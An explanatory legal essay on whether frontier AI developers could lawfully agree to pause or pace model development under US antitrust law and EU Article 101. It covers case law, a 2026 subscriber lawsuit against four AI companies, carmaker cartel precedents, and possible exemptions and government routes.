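An output restriction is an agreement between rivals to limit how much they produce or supply. If rival developers agree to stop training or releasing new models for six months, customers get fewer new models than they otherwise would. Felstead (2026) therefore concludes in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that a court could treat a joint pause as illegal per se.

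The leading case is *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984). The National Collegiate Athletic Association (NCAA), which runs American college sport, limited how many football games each college could show on television, and two universities challenged the plan. The Supreme Court said that courts ordinarily condemn price fixing and output limits between competitors per se "because the probability that these practices are anticompetitive is so high". But it applied the rule of reason here because a sports league cannot exist unless its members agree on some restraints, such as the rules of the game and the length of the season. The NCAA still lost because its plan raised prices and reduced the number of games on air, and the Court found no benefit to competition to justify this.

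AI developers would find it hard to use the exception for sports leagues. They already make and sell models without an agreement among themselves, so they could hardly argue that the product needs one. They might instead argue that judges have never seen an agreement like this and should study its effects before condemning it. Courts do sometimes decline to apply the per se rule to unfamiliar arrangements. But in *Arizona v. Maricopa County Medical Society* (1982), a case about doctors who had agreed on maximum fees, the Supreme Court refused to justify the rule again for each industry that was new to antitrust litigation. The developers' argument might therefore depend on whether a judge sees an AI pause as a new type of agreement or as an old type in a new industry.

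### Safety as a defence

Even under the rule of reason, developers might not be able to defend an agreement by arguing that their products are dangerous. The National Society of Professional Engineers' ethics rule barred members from bidding against each other on price. The society argued that price competition would lead to cheap, careless work that could endanger the public. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected this defence as a "frontal assault" on the Sherman Act's basic policy. The Court reasoned that Congress had already decided that competition benefits the public, so an industry could not justify restricting it by showing that it causes harm.

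The argument for a joint AI pause is uncomfortably similar. Each developer would be more careful if it did not fear losing customers to a faster rival, so the developers want to limit that rivalry. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked a panel of unnamed antitrust experts about such agreements for *AI & Antitrust* (2026). One thought the engineers' case "arguably" stopped courts from weighing safety against harm to competition, and worried that judges who accepted safety as a justification would soon be asked to accept other social goals. Another thought the ordinary rule of reason could handle the legitimate cooperation that developers need at present.

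They may have different kinds of cooperation in mind. Safety can count under the rule of reason when it makes the product better. If several developers adopt a common test that lets customers compare models and trust the results, the developers can argue that the test improved competition. That argument is harder to make for a pause, which would mainly benefit people who may never buy a model. Felstead suggests that a court might be more lenient because the possible harm from AI is catastrophic and falls on outsiders. That is a reasonable argument for changing the law, but under the present test it is hard to count a benefit to outsiders as a benefit to competition.

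Even an agreement on a common safety standard may break competition law. In *Allied Tube & Conduit v. Indian Head* (1988), makers of steel pipes for electrical wiring packed the annual meeting of a fire-safety association with new members, who voted down a proposal to approve plastic pipes. The steel makers had spoken of fire risks, but they also stood to lose sales. The Supreme Court accepted that safety standards can help competition if experts set them on the merits and the procedure keeps out members with a stake in the result, but it did not think this vote qualified for protection. The case is part of the long history of anticompetitive standards "under color of safety justifications" that one of the Chamber's experts had in mind.

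The AI companies met similar suspicion when they sought an exemption from antitrust law in autumn 2026. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, called the request a ruse. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reported that the administration saw it as a way to keep out competitors.

### Three ways to pause

*Coordinated pausing* (2023), by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, describes how a joint pause could work. Evaluators test frontier models for dangerous capabilities. If developer A's model fails, perhaps because it gives useful help with biological weapons, A stops training it and stops work on similar models. Developers B and C receive a warning and also stop work on similar models. During the pause, all three investigate the capability, add safeguards, and publish no related research. They resume only when the models meet agreed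 safety thresholds. Felstead compares several versions of the scheme, and the legal risk rises with the strength of the commitment.

In the loosest version, each developer decides for itself whether to pause. B hears that A's model failed and chooses to pause, perhaps because of public pressure, but hasn't promised anyone that it will. This carries little risk under section 1 because there is no agreement. But if C sees that A and B have stopped and expects to gain by carrying on, nothing in the arrangement prevents C from doing so.

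Each developer could instead sign its own contract with the same auditor, who tests everyone's frontier models and tells developers when to stop. B promises to pause if its own model fails, and also if the auditor reports that A's model has failed. A and B have no contract with each other, and an independent auditor using objective tests would give them a respectable argument that the rule of reason applies. Felstead still sees a substantial problem in B's second promise, because it would keep B's product off the market when A's model fails.

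A plaintiff would probably call the auditor's contracts a hub-and-spoke conspiracy, with the auditor as the hub, and try to prove an understanding among the developers. If each developer knew the others had made the same promise, their position would be much like that of the film distributors in *Interstate Circuit*. If the developers dropped the second promise and each agreed only to hold back its own failed models, their contracts would look more like ordinary product certification. But B could then keep working on a model with the same dangerous capability until the auditor tested it, and would gain on A in the meantime.

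In the strictest version, all the developers formally agree with each other to submit to testing, report failures and pause. This would be the most reliable of the three versions, but also the one a court is most likely to condemn per se as an output restriction. Alaga and Schuett also considered a legal requirement to pause, which would avoid this problem because a company that obeys a statute is not conspiring with its rivals.

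Felstead's broader point is that the features that would make a pause hold are also good evidence of an agreement.

| Feature | Why the pause needs it | How a plaintiff could use it |
|---|---|---|
| Written commitment | Developers know what their rivals have promised | It states the terms of the agreement |
| Notice of failed tests | Everyone knows when to stop | It documents contact between rivals about unreleased products |
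| Verification | No developer has to trust a rival's word | It suggests that each stopped because the others did |
| Penalty for breaking the pause | Cheating stops being profitable | It shows that no developer was free to decide alone |

In a 2026 essay about AI systems that could design their own successors, Anthropic said it expected to slow down or pause if other frontier developers "also did so in a verifiable manner". It added that a credible pause must specify "what triggers it, what lifts it, and who adjudicates". A contract between competitors would need to settle the same three points.

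Section 1 could also apply to OpenAI's promise to stop competing with a rival that comes close to building AGI and start assisting it. OpenAI could stop competing on its own initiative, but the rival would presumably have to accept its help. Felstead thinks the two companies could then have an agreement to restrict output, though much would depend on its terms.

### An essay, three replies and a lawsuit

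The question reached a court in September 2026. The developers had not publicly signed anything like a formal agreement to pause, so the case mainly tests the first step in the analysis.

The plaintiffs trace the events back to the July staff statement on pacing, whose signatories included executives of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. They also allege that company representatives have since met regularly in a working group (Levine, 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Sued Over Alleged AI Slowdown*).

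On the morning of September 12, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He argued that developers should increase their models' capabilities more slowly, and he asked for "industry-wide coordination". The plaintiffs emphasise his statement that coordination would let developers slow down "without sacrificing commercial advantage". Within about an hour, Elon Musk, who runs SpaceXAI, wrote on social media that "Dario is right". Altman said he agreed with Amodei and promised that OpenAI would take the first step in the plan. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called the essay the right path forward and linked it to an industry standards body he had proposed in the summer.

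Amodei had seen the legal problem and suggested that the government could "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). Altman replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption or a new law to begin. On September 15 Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

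Three days later, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued all four companies in the federal court for the Northern District of California. Their only claim, in *Buist v. Anthropic*, is under section 1. They want to represent paying subscribers nationwide, and they seek triple damages and an order ending the alleged agreement.

Antitrust plaintiffs usually have to find evidence of a secret agreement, but these plaintiffs wrote that the defendants had "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public" what they were doing. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, found no internal documents or confidential witnesses in the complaint, which relies on executives' public statements and press reports. The plaintiffs treat Amodei's essay as an offer and his rivals' replies as acceptance. They also cite the request for a waiver as a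 sign that executives knew they were coordinating and went ahead anyway. They do not claim that the companies' fears about safety are fake, and they may not need to after *Professional Engineers*.

Lawyers are likely to argue most over whether there was an agreement at all. The replies to Amodei can be read as agreement with an opinion. Musk's three words do not commit SpaceXAI to delay anything, and none of the quoted statements specifies a model to hold back, a date or a maximum rate of progress. The plaintiffs can cite *Interstate Circuit*, in which rival film distributors accepted an invitation that each knew the others had received. But those distributors then imposed the requested ticket prices, and the plaintiffs cannot yet point to a product that all four AI companies held back.

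The private talks could matter more than the posts. Discussing how to test models and share warnings would be close to ordinary safety cooperation, but the plaintiffs would have a much stronger case if the companies discussed when each would train or release its next model. The plaintiffs would normally get internal records of those talks only if the judge lets the case proceed. SpaceXAI seems better placed than the others because Lehane's confirmation covered only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

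The companies' requests to the government should not by themselves break competition law. Since *Eastern Railroad Presidents Conference v. Noerr Motor Freight* (1961), the Supreme Court has generally protected rivals who jointly ask the government for a law, even one that would reduce competition. The July statement was largely such a request. The plaintiffs say they do not object to the companies seeking regulation or an exemption. Huamani reported their view that the companies took a "shortcut" by agreeing among themselves.

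Anthropic's prospectus, which appeared a month after the plaintiffs sued, may have slightly helped their case. On Mowshowitz's reading, the company told investors that it would lose to its rivals if it failed to build AI that improves AI. If so, slowing down alone would be against its commercial interest, and courts treat unexplained acts against a company's own interest as a hint that rivals have an understanding. But Anthropic announced its November delay by itself, and it can point to its security and alignment work as an innocent explanation.

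Consumer harm is the other weak point, because the subscribers' prices did not go up. They argue that a subscription includes ongoing improvements, so a customer who pays the same price for slower improvement has in effect paid too much. If an agreement made a $20 monthly subscription worth only $18, ten million subscribers would lose $240 million over a year, and the court would triple that to $720 million.

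To prove such a loss, the plaintiffs would have to show how good the models would have been without the alleged agreement. They concede that models take months to develop and that the agreement's effect has not yet reached customers. METR's finding that Anthropic's progress had sped up will not help them, although progress could have been faster still without the agreement. They have to prove less to get the order ending the agreement, because federal law lets a private plaintiff seek such an order before a threatened loss occurs.

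The case is at a very early stage. Levine reported on October 3 that the plaintiffs had served all four companies and that none had responded. OpenAI's response was due on October 14 and the others' on October 15. The first case conference is set for December 23. The court had not approved the class of subscribers, and the plaintiffs had not proved any of their allegations.

### Carmakers that agreed to hold back

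Competition authorities have also acted against large manufacturers for agreeing to limit technical progress. Two such cases, one American and one European, concerned carmakers and cleaner exhaust.

In January 1969 the US Justice Department sued General Motors, Ford, Chrysler, American Motors and their trade association over smog controls. The carmakers had worked together on the problem since 1953, and in 1955 they had agreed to share their patents on pollution equipment without charging royalties. They presented this as a way to spread useful inventions quickly, but the government alleged that it had the opposite effect. A company gains little by inventing first if it has to share its invention with every rival for free.

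The government also alleged that the carmakers had agreed on when to introduce pollution controls. One device sent fumes leaking from the crankcase back into the engine to be burned. According to the complaint, the companies could have fitted it to cars across the country for the 1962 model year, and some were willing to, but they agreed to wait until 1963. The government said they later tried to delay exhaust controls in California in a similar way.

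The carmakers settled in the autumn of 1969, so no court ruled on whether their earlier agreement was illegal. They promised not to conspire to delay pollution controls and agreed to license the patents freely, but admitted nothing and paid no fine. The case does show that prosecutors were willing to treat a shared timetable for new technology as an antitrust offence, even when it came out of a research programme with a respectable public purpose.

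The European Commission, which enforces EU competition law, went further in July 2021. It found that Daimler, BMW and the Volkswagen group had colluded from 2009 to 2014 on cleaning diesel exhaust. Their cars injected a urea solution called AdBlue into the exhaust to remove harmful nitrogen oxides. Using more AdBlue cleaned the exhaust more thoroughly but required a bigger tank or more frequent refills. At regular technical meetings, the companies agreed on tank sizes and on how far a car should travel between refills. They also assured one another that none would compete by cleaning better than the law required.

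The Commission fined Volkswagen about €502 million and BMW about €373 million. Daimler avoided a fine of about €727 million because it had revealed the cartel. The Commission had never before punished a cartel solely for limiting technical development, with no agreement on prices or customers, so it reduced the fines by 20%.

AI developers could object that the carmakers suppressed a technology that protected the public, whereas a pause would suppress one that might endanger it. This moral difference is real and would probably affect whether an authority brought a case. But the agreement would still take much the same form, with rivals settling how far or how fast each will develop its product.

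The cases are also a warning for developers who only want common rules. Developers could agree to run a minimum set of safety tests and still compete by doing more, but agreeing not to exceed that minimum would repeat the carmakers' mistake. The Commission raised no concerns about some of the carmakers' cooperation, such as their common design for the AdBlue filler neck.

### Article 101 and its exceptions

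The Commission brought the diesel case under Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union. Article 101(1) prohibits agreements between companies that may affect trade between member states and that have the object or effect of restricting competition. One of its examples is an agreement to "limit or control production, markets, technical development, or investment". An American developer that sells models in Europe can be liable for an agreement made in California if the agreement has substantial effects in the EU. The Commission can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide annual turnover.

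Article 101 also covers "concerted practices", in which companies knowingly cooperate without reaching an agreement. A single meeting can be enough if rivals exchange sensitive information and then take it into account. Public statements are usually less suspicious, but the Commission warns in its guidelines that a company's announcement, followed by announcements from its competitors, can be a way of reaching a common understanding. On this point, Amodei and the executives who answered him may have taken a greater risk in Europe than at home.

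European courts have been somewhat more open than American ones to public-interest arguments. In *Wouters* (2002), the EU's Court of Justice allowed the Dutch bar to forbid partnerships between lawyers and accountants, because the rule protected lawyers' independence. But in *European Superleague Company* (2023), the court held that this reasoning cannot justify an agreement whose object is to restrict competition. The Commission put the carmakers' agreement in that category, and an agreement between AI developers to delay new models could easily fall into it too.

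Such an agreement can still be lawful under the third paragraph of Article 101, which has no close American equivalent. The companies must prove four things. The agreement must improve production or distribution, or promote technical or economic progress. Consumers must get a fair share of the benefit. The restrictions must be indispensable. The companies must not be able to eliminate competition for a substantial part of the products in question.

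Five developers that agreed to a 90-day testing period could make a decent case on the first two points. They could argue that safer models are technical progress. The Commission's 2023 guidelines also let companies count some benefits to society if the affected customers are a substantial part of the group that benefits. Almost everyone who uses AI would gain from avoiding a catastrophe, although the developers would need evidence that the testing made one less likely. They would then have to show that a shorter period, or separate testing by each company, would not have worked.

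The fourth condition is a particular problem for pacing. A pause is useful only if nearly every frontier developer joins, and the more of them join, the less competition remains. The developers could reply that they would still compete on price, service and existing models during the 90 days. They would have to judge for themselves whether that meets the condition, because the Commission stopped taking notifications of agreements for routine approval in 2004. They would learn whether they were right only if someone challenged them.

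Building a system jointly is legally safer because the EU's research and development block exemption, Regulation 2023/1066, automatically exempts whole categories of joint research. The Commission reasons that such cooperation is most likely to promote progress when the partners bring complementary skills or assets. If the partners compete with each other, their combined share of the relevant market must not exceed 25% when they sign. Two competitors with shares of 10% and 12% would qualify, but two with 15% each would not. An agreement above the limit can still be legal, but the partners must show that it individually meets the conditions of Article 101.

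While joint research continues, the exemption lets partners promise not to do competing research in the same field, so two small developers could give up their separate models and build one together. Afterwards, each must be free to do research independently. An agreement that limits the partners' output or sales generally loses the exemption, whatever their market share. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google would almost certainly have a combined share above the 25% limit in any market for frontier models, so they could not use the exemption for a joint model, let alone a pause.

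## Can the authorities clear or exempt such an agreement?

In the United States, companies can still ask the antitrust agencies about an agreement in advance, and Congress has reduced or removed liability for several kinds of cooperation. Most of these routes could cover joint testing or shared warnings, but few could cover a pause.

### Asking the enforcers first

Companies can describe a plan to the Justice Department and ask whether it would sue to stop them. The department investigates and may then publish a business review letter stating its present enforcement intentions. It considers only proposed conduct, so Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind could not use a letter to clear the talks they have already held. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition law alongside the department, gives advisory opinions on novel or important questions.

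A favourable answer gives limited protection. The Justice Department can change its mind, although it says it has never brought criminal charges over conduct that a company had disclosed fully and truthfully in its request. The FTC can also withdraw its advice, but it will not pursue a company that relied on the Commission's opinion in good faith and stops promptly when told. State attorneys general and private plaintiffs can sue despite a favourable answer from either agency.

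According to Just Security, both procedures often take months, which is too slow when researchers at one company find a weakness that attackers could exploit in another's model. The agencies have moved faster in an emergency. In March 2020 they promised to answer requests about COVID-19 projects within seven days of receiving the information they needed. On April 4 the department cleared a plan by McKesson and four other medical distributors to speed up deliveries of protective equipment.

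A letter would suit a detailed plan for joint testing or for exchanging security warnings. In a fairly close precedent from October 2014, the department said it would not challenge a platform that CyberPoint, a security company, had designed for businesses to share information about cyberattacks. A letter is much less promising for a pause, because the department would have to promise not to challenge what a court might condemn per se, and subscribers like those in *Buist v. Anthropic* could sue anyway.

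### The research Act and its exclusions

Congress passed the National Cooperative Research Act in 1984 because it feared that antitrust law was discouraging American companies from doing research together. In 1993 it extended the law to joint production and renamed it the National Cooperative Research and Production Act. A venture doesn't need approval under the law. Within 90 days of signing a written agreement, the partners notify the Justice Department and the FTC of who they are and what they intend to do, and the government publishes a summary.

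Courts must judge a qualifying venture under the rule of reason, in both federal and state antitrust cases. Once the partners have given notice, a plaintiff who wins can collect only actual losses, with interest and legal costs. Private suits remain possible but are a much smaller threat. Subscribers who had lost $240 million could claim only that sum, not three times as much.

*How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026) argues that a well-drafted safety project could qualify, since the Act covers experiments, prototype testing and the exchange of research information, but warns that the Act excludes agreements to restrict output. The exclusions go further, and three of them matter especially for AI developers.

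The Act does not protect an agreement that restricts what the partners produce outside the venture. It also excludes most restrictions on how they market or provide their products, so it would not protect a promise to delay a release. It does not protect restrictions on the partners' "other research and development activities" either, except those reasonably needed to prevent misuse of the venture's results or a partner's secrets.

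Suppose two developers set up a joint laboratory to test models for dangerous capabilities. They can share methods and results, and each can promise not to use the other's confidential techniques in its own projects. If they also promise not to train any model above a certain size until the laboratory finishes its work, the Act does not cover that promise, and ordinary antitrust law would apply to it. The testing should still keep its protection.

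American law is stricter than the EU's research exemption, which lets small competitors agree to give up competing research. If two American developers agreed to build one model jointly and abandon their separate models, they could notify the joint model under the Act, but not the promise to abandon their separate ones. The limit on damages for joint production applies only if the main production facilities are in the United States, so developers that trained the model mostly in data centres abroad might lose it.

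In 2004 Congress made the same protection available to bodies that develop voluntary standards, provided their procedures are open and balanced, with due process and a right of appeal. The Frontier Model Forum could not qualify merely by publishing a standard written by its six members. Even if a body did qualify, the companies taking part would still be exposed to triple damages, because the protection does not cover them.

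Written agreements also suit planned projects better than urgent contact between researchers. A laboratory with a budget and a two-year programme needs a contract anyway, but a researcher may want to warn a counterpart about a new attack the same night. Just Security notes that the notification process is of little help with that kind of contact.

### Agreements that the government sponsors

Section 708 of the Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president, or a senior official with delegated authority, approve voluntary agreements among companies. The president must first find that conditions may pose what the U.S. Code calls "a direct threat to the national defense or its preparedness programs". The attorney general must also find that the companies could not reasonably achieve the agreement's purpose through a less anticompetitive agreement or without any agreement.

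The Congressional Research Service's *The Role of Section 708 of the Defense Production Act* (2020) explains that a government sponsor must then call or approve each meeting at which participants make decisions. The companies must also keep records and give them to the attorney general or the FTC's chair on request.

In return, the companies get a defence against civil and criminal claims under federal and state antitrust law. It is weaker than the immunity that Congress allowed in 1950 and removed in 1975. A plaintiff can still sue, and the companies must prove that they followed the Act and the terms of the agreement and did not act for the purpose of violating antitrust law. The defence probably doesn't cover claims under state consumer protection law, so an AI subscriber who could not bring an antitrust claim might argue instead that the companies had used unfair business practices.

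The pandemic gives some idea of how long an agreement might take. President Trump authorised voluntary agreements on medical supplies on March 27, 2020. The Federal Emergency Management Agency published a draft on May 19, and the final agreement took effect on August 17, almost five months after the president's order. AI developers could not assume the process would be faster for them, since the government had strong reasons to hurry then too.

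A section 708 agreement would be quite well suited to combating distillation. The Trump administration promised in April 2026 to help companies coordinate against it, and it treats Chinese developers' copying of American models as a security problem. A joint testing programme could also qualify if officials tied it to a threat such as cyberattacks on power stations.

Pacing fits section 708 less easily. eCFR's *Voluntary Agreements Under Section 708 of the Defense Production Act of 1950* describes the purpose of such agreements as "developing preparedness programs and expanding productive capacity and supply". A pause would reduce supply, at least for a while. Developers could argue that a pause is a preparedness programme because it would give the country time to strengthen its defences, but nobody seems to have tested this argument. They would also need an administration that agreed.

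### Supervision, and orders

Companies sometimes escape antitrust law because a state has authorised and supervised what they do. In *Parker v. Brown* (1943), a raisin producer challenged a California programme designed to raise prices by limiting how many raisins growers could sell. More than nine-tenths of the raisins went to other states or abroad. The Supreme Court held that the Sherman Act did not forbid the programme, because the restraint came from the state.

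A state could in principle do the same for an AI pause. The Court later set two conditions in *California Retail Liquor Dealers v. Midcal Aluminum* (1980). The state must clearly express a policy of replacing competition, and it must actively supervise the private companies that carry it out. The Court applied the supervision condition in *North Carolina State Board of Dental Examiners v. FTC* (2015), where a state board with a majority of practising dentists had driven cheaper teeth-whitening businesses out of the market. It refused immunity because no disinterested official had reviewed the board's decisions.

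For AI, a state legislature would have to authorise coordinated delays, and state officials would have to examine each one and have the power to reject or change it. If both conditions were met, the companies would be immune from federal antitrust suits, including private ones, which is much stronger protection than a business review letter gives. But passing the law and finding qualified staff could easily take more than a year, and Congress could override the state.

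Federal supervision can also displace antitrust law, though courts are reluctant to assume that Congress intended this. In *Credit Suisse v. Billing* (2007), investors accused investment banks of colluding over sales of new shares. The Supreme Court threw out the antitrust claims because the securities regulator had authority over the practices, actively used it, and might have disagreed with an antitrust court about which cooperation was lawful. No federal agency supervises cooperation between AI developers in a comparable way.

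Informal encouragement from the government, even from the White House, would not protect AI developers from antitrust suits by their subscribers. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940), oil companies that had bought up surplus petrol to support its price argued that federal officials knew of the scheme and approved. The Supreme Court said the companies could have gained immunity only by the method Congress had laid down.

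A legislature could instead order every frontier developer to stop when a model reaches a specified capability. Felstead considers this the cleanest solution but the least likely to happen soon. Developers that obeyed such a law would be largely safe from antitrust claims if they added no terms of their own. If Congress required a 60-day wait and five developers privately agreed on 90, the extra 30 days would be their own restraint and could be open to an antitrust claim.

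Under section 707 of the Defense Production Act, nobody is liable for damages or penalties for "any act or failure to act" that results from complying with an order under the Act, even if a court later finds the order invalid. That should protect a developer that kept a model off the market because of such an order. It is harder to say whether the president could lawfully order that.

None of these American routes binds the European Commission, so developers that joined a pause permitted in the US might still have to defend it under Article 101 if it affected their customers in the EU.

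### The missing guidelines

The Justice Department and the FTC issued their Antitrust Guidelines for Collaborations Among Competitors in 2000, and for 24 years companies could at least consult them to see how the agencies assessed such agreements. The guidelines included "safety zones" for projects that the agencies would normally not challenge. One covered collaborations whose members together had no more than 20% of each affected market. Another covered joint research if at least three other independent groups had the resources and the incentive to do closely competing research.

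Anthropic, OpenAI and Google might have used the research zone for a joint safety laboratory if they could point to three capable groups outside it, perhaps at Meta, Microsoft and SpaceXAI. If those companies had joined too, the developers would probably have had to defend the project without the zone's protection. The zones did not cover agreements that were illegal per se, so restoring the old text would not make a pause legally safe.

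The agencies withdrew the guidelines in December 2024 without replacing them. Andrew Ferguson, then an FTC commissioner, voted against the withdrawal and now chairs the commission. When the agencies opened a public inquiry into new guidance in February 2026, he said the withdrawal had "left millions of businesses in the dark", according to the FTC. The announcement listed algorithmic pricing and data sharing as possible topics but did not mention AI safety.

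Several organisations raised it anyway. The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), a free-market group, devoted its comments to guidance on AI safety and security. The Mercatus Center at George Mason University asked the agencies to judge joint safety testing and standards under the rule of reason and, where appropriate, to create safe harbours for them, which are defined conditions under which the authorities treat conduct as lawful.

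The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026) described the agencies as still revising the guidelines in July. By early December there was no sign of a new version, or of a business review letter or advisory opinion on AI safety. The agencies may lack a concrete proposal to assess. Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk* reported in September that a senior US official wanted to hear more about possible safety collaborations before deciding whether they were a problem.

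Cybersecurity is an encouraging but slow precedent. Companies once told officials that antitrust worries kept them from warning competitors about attacks. In April 2014 the agencies issued a statement that antitrust law should not block legitimate sharing of cyber threat information. The statement could not stop private suits, and 20 months later, in December 2015, Congress enacted an exemption for such sharing. The exemption covered only sharing and related assistance, so nobody had to decide whether rivals could delay their products.

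### The dispute over an exemption

Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, used the 2015 law as a model for the bill they introduced on July 23, 2026. Their Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act would protect companies that share information or help one another against six kinds of AI security risk. These include theft by hostile states, help with biological weapons, and substantial loss of human ability to oversee or disable an AI system. Unlike the 2015 law, the bill would also protect coordinated delays in developing or releasing models.

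Under the sponsors' conditions, companies would have to prove that they acted in good faith and for the "exclusive purpose" of addressing a listed risk. They would also have to notify the Justice Department before any coordinated delay, and the department could ask a court to stop conduct likely to make the risks worse.

Requiring safety to be the exclusive purpose may be too strict for a pause. A developer that holds back a model for safety reasons usually also wants to avoid losing customers to rivals, which is why it seeks an agreement. A plaintiff could use Amodei's remark about not sacrificing "commercial advantage" to argue that safety was not the only purpose. Changing the wording to "main purpose" would protect more genuine pauses and probably some false ones.

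Gold (2026) reported on September 17, in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, that senators had secured a narrow exemption in the annual defence policy bill. No AI exemption had become law by early December.

The developers' case depends on the claim that antitrust law is what keeps them from cooperating. Some evidence supports this. The Frontier Model Forum's members have avoided discussing how to counter distillation, although they all have a commercial interest in stopping it, and rivalry alone can hardly explain that. But antitrust law did not prevent the joint tests of 2025 or METR's common assessment in 2026. Supporters of the Banks–Schiff bill concede in Just Security that competition and personal rivalries may also limit cooperation.

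The companies could test their claim by asking for a business review letter on a specific plan to fight distillation. A refusal would strengthen their request to Congress. If the department agreed, they could start work, although private parties could still sue them. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, Evan Miller, a lawyer at the firm V&E, says he thinks the companies have more room than the debate suggests, and he points to existing routes with different degrees of protection and oversight.

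Felstead accepts that antitrust law should treat agreements between competitors with suspicion, especially in an industry as concentrated as AI, and he opposes a general exemption. His March article proposes amending the research Act to cover output restrictions "demonstrably linked to risk mitigation", under a public, time-limited and reviewable process. Companies could agree to pause over a newly discovered dangerous capability, but not over a general feeling that progress was too fast. The amendment would therefore fit Alaga and Schuett's scheme, in which a failed test starts the pause, much better than Amodei's wish for slower progress across the whole industry.

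The Trump administration saw the request as an attempt to shut out competitors. On September 15, Ferguson said "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that sought an antitrust exemption and new regulation at the same time, though he stressed that this was his personal opinion (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). The charge of "moat-digging" came a month later; a moat is whatever protects a company from new rivals. The disagreement may partly be about what the companies wanted. Amodei had written of a "narrow waiver", while Law360 described approaches to Congress and regulators for a broad exemption.

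The moat argument is weaker against a pause on its own, because if the three leading developers stop for six months and nobody else has to, smaller companies get six months to catch up. Ferguson was more persuasive that leaders could leave newcomers with heavy costs and little chance to undercut them if they combined writing the safety standards, persuading Congress to impose them on everyone and coordinating their own releases. An exemption that covered only the members' own delays and gave them no say in who else may release a model would avoid much of this danger.

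David Sacks, the investor President Trump chose as his AI adviser after the 2024 election, thinks companies can slow down on their own. He is right that the law allows this, but Anthropic's delay in November did little to slow development.

Several companies could still slow down separately if each watched the others. But a public offer to slow down if others do carries some legal risk, even if nobody accepts. In 2006 the FTC acted against Valassis, a publisher of newspaper advertising inserts, for using a call with investors to invite its main competitor to end a price war.

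Some critics want safety talks without an exemption. Hanley and Rao propose a structure for such talks to use until Washington offers better leadership. Industry associations commonly run risky meetings with a lawyer present, a written agenda, and no discussion of prices or launch dates. AI companies could compare test methods and report dangerous capabilities under similar rules. They could not coordinate a pause that way, because they would have to discuss launch dates.

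In The Capitol Forum's *The AI Industry Wants Out of the Law* (2026), the law professor Zephyr Teachout treats the request as part of a wider campaign. She argues that immunity for collusion, a special regulator for AI and the removal of state AI laws would all free the industry from ordinary law. Her argument is strong against granting all three together, but less convincing against a limited defence that companies must prove in court and that officials can supervise.

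Most of the antitrust experts whom the U.S. Chamber of Commerce consulted in November also opposed an exemption, but many welcomed guidance, including business review letters. One preferred guidance because the agencies can amend or withdraw it more easily than Congress can repeal a statute. That flexibility is useful in a fast-moving industry, but it also means companies can lose guidance they rely on, as happened in December 2024 when the agencies withdrew guidance that had stood for 24 years. Another expert preferred regulating frontier developers directly and in advance, arguing that they had already shown they would not put safety first.

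Guidance would probably be enough for most joint testing and information sharing, where the law is already fairly favourable and lawyers mainly need reassurance. It would not be enough for pacing, because the agencies cannot change the per se rule and a developer that relied on their views could still lose a private suit for triple damages.

| Route | Joint testing | Shared security information | Common standards | Pacing |
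|---|---|---|---|---|
| Business review letter or FTC opinion | Good fit for a detailed plan | Good fit, if the answer comes in time | Good fit if the procedure is open | Unlikely, and private suits remain |
| Research Act | Good fit under a written agreement | Only as part of a research venture | Protects the standards body, not its members | Excluded |
| Section 708 agreement | Possible if tied to national defence | Good fit, especially against distillation | Possible if tied to national defence | Doubtful |
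| State authorisation and active supervision | Possible, but more than it needs | Possible, but slow to set up | Strong protection | Possible, with review of each delay |
| Federal supervision | No suitable regulator yet | No suitable regulator yet | No suitable regulator yet | No suitable regulator yet |
| Statute that orders the conduct | Strong protection | Strong protection | Strong protection | Strongest option |
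| New agency guidelines (not issued) | Helpful | Helpful | Helpful | Little help |
| Banks–Schiff bill (not enacted) | Covered for listed risks | Covered for listed risks | Covered only as help against listed risks | Covered after notice, if safety is the only purpose |

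## What can United States authorities already require?

Congress has never created a regulator for frontier AI, but federal agencies can give AI developers some binding orders under laws written for weapons technology, defence production, consumer fraud and the sale of shares. Officials also get a lot from developers by asking, and in the summer of 2026 it became hard to tell these requests from orders.

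### Orders under older laws

Export controls are the strongest of these powers. Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the Commerce Department can require a licence before a company sends sensitive goods, software or technical knowledge abroad. Its regulations also treat releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export. The department can issue a general rule or notify one company that it needs a licence for one product. A company that exports without a required licence risks a civil penalty of more than $370,000 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. Wilful violators can go to prison for up to 20 years.

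For AI, the department has mostly used the Act to restrict China's access to chips. It has much less control over open-weight models, because the regulations generally exempt software that its maker has made public. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that once the weights are public, export controls can work only at the right chokepoints.

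Besides protecting agreements between competitors, the Defense Production Act lets the president demand information from companies under section 705. In October 2023 President Biden used the Act to make developers report on any model they trained, or planned to train, with more than 10²⁶ operations, including the results of safety tests. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025, but a later president could issue a similar one. Section 101 lets the president put defence orders ahead of a company's other work and allocate materials, services and facilities. The government could use it to get a model or a data centre before other customers. Because the power is for increasing and speeding up supply, using it to slow down training would stretch it. Both sections lapse unless Congress periodically renews them.

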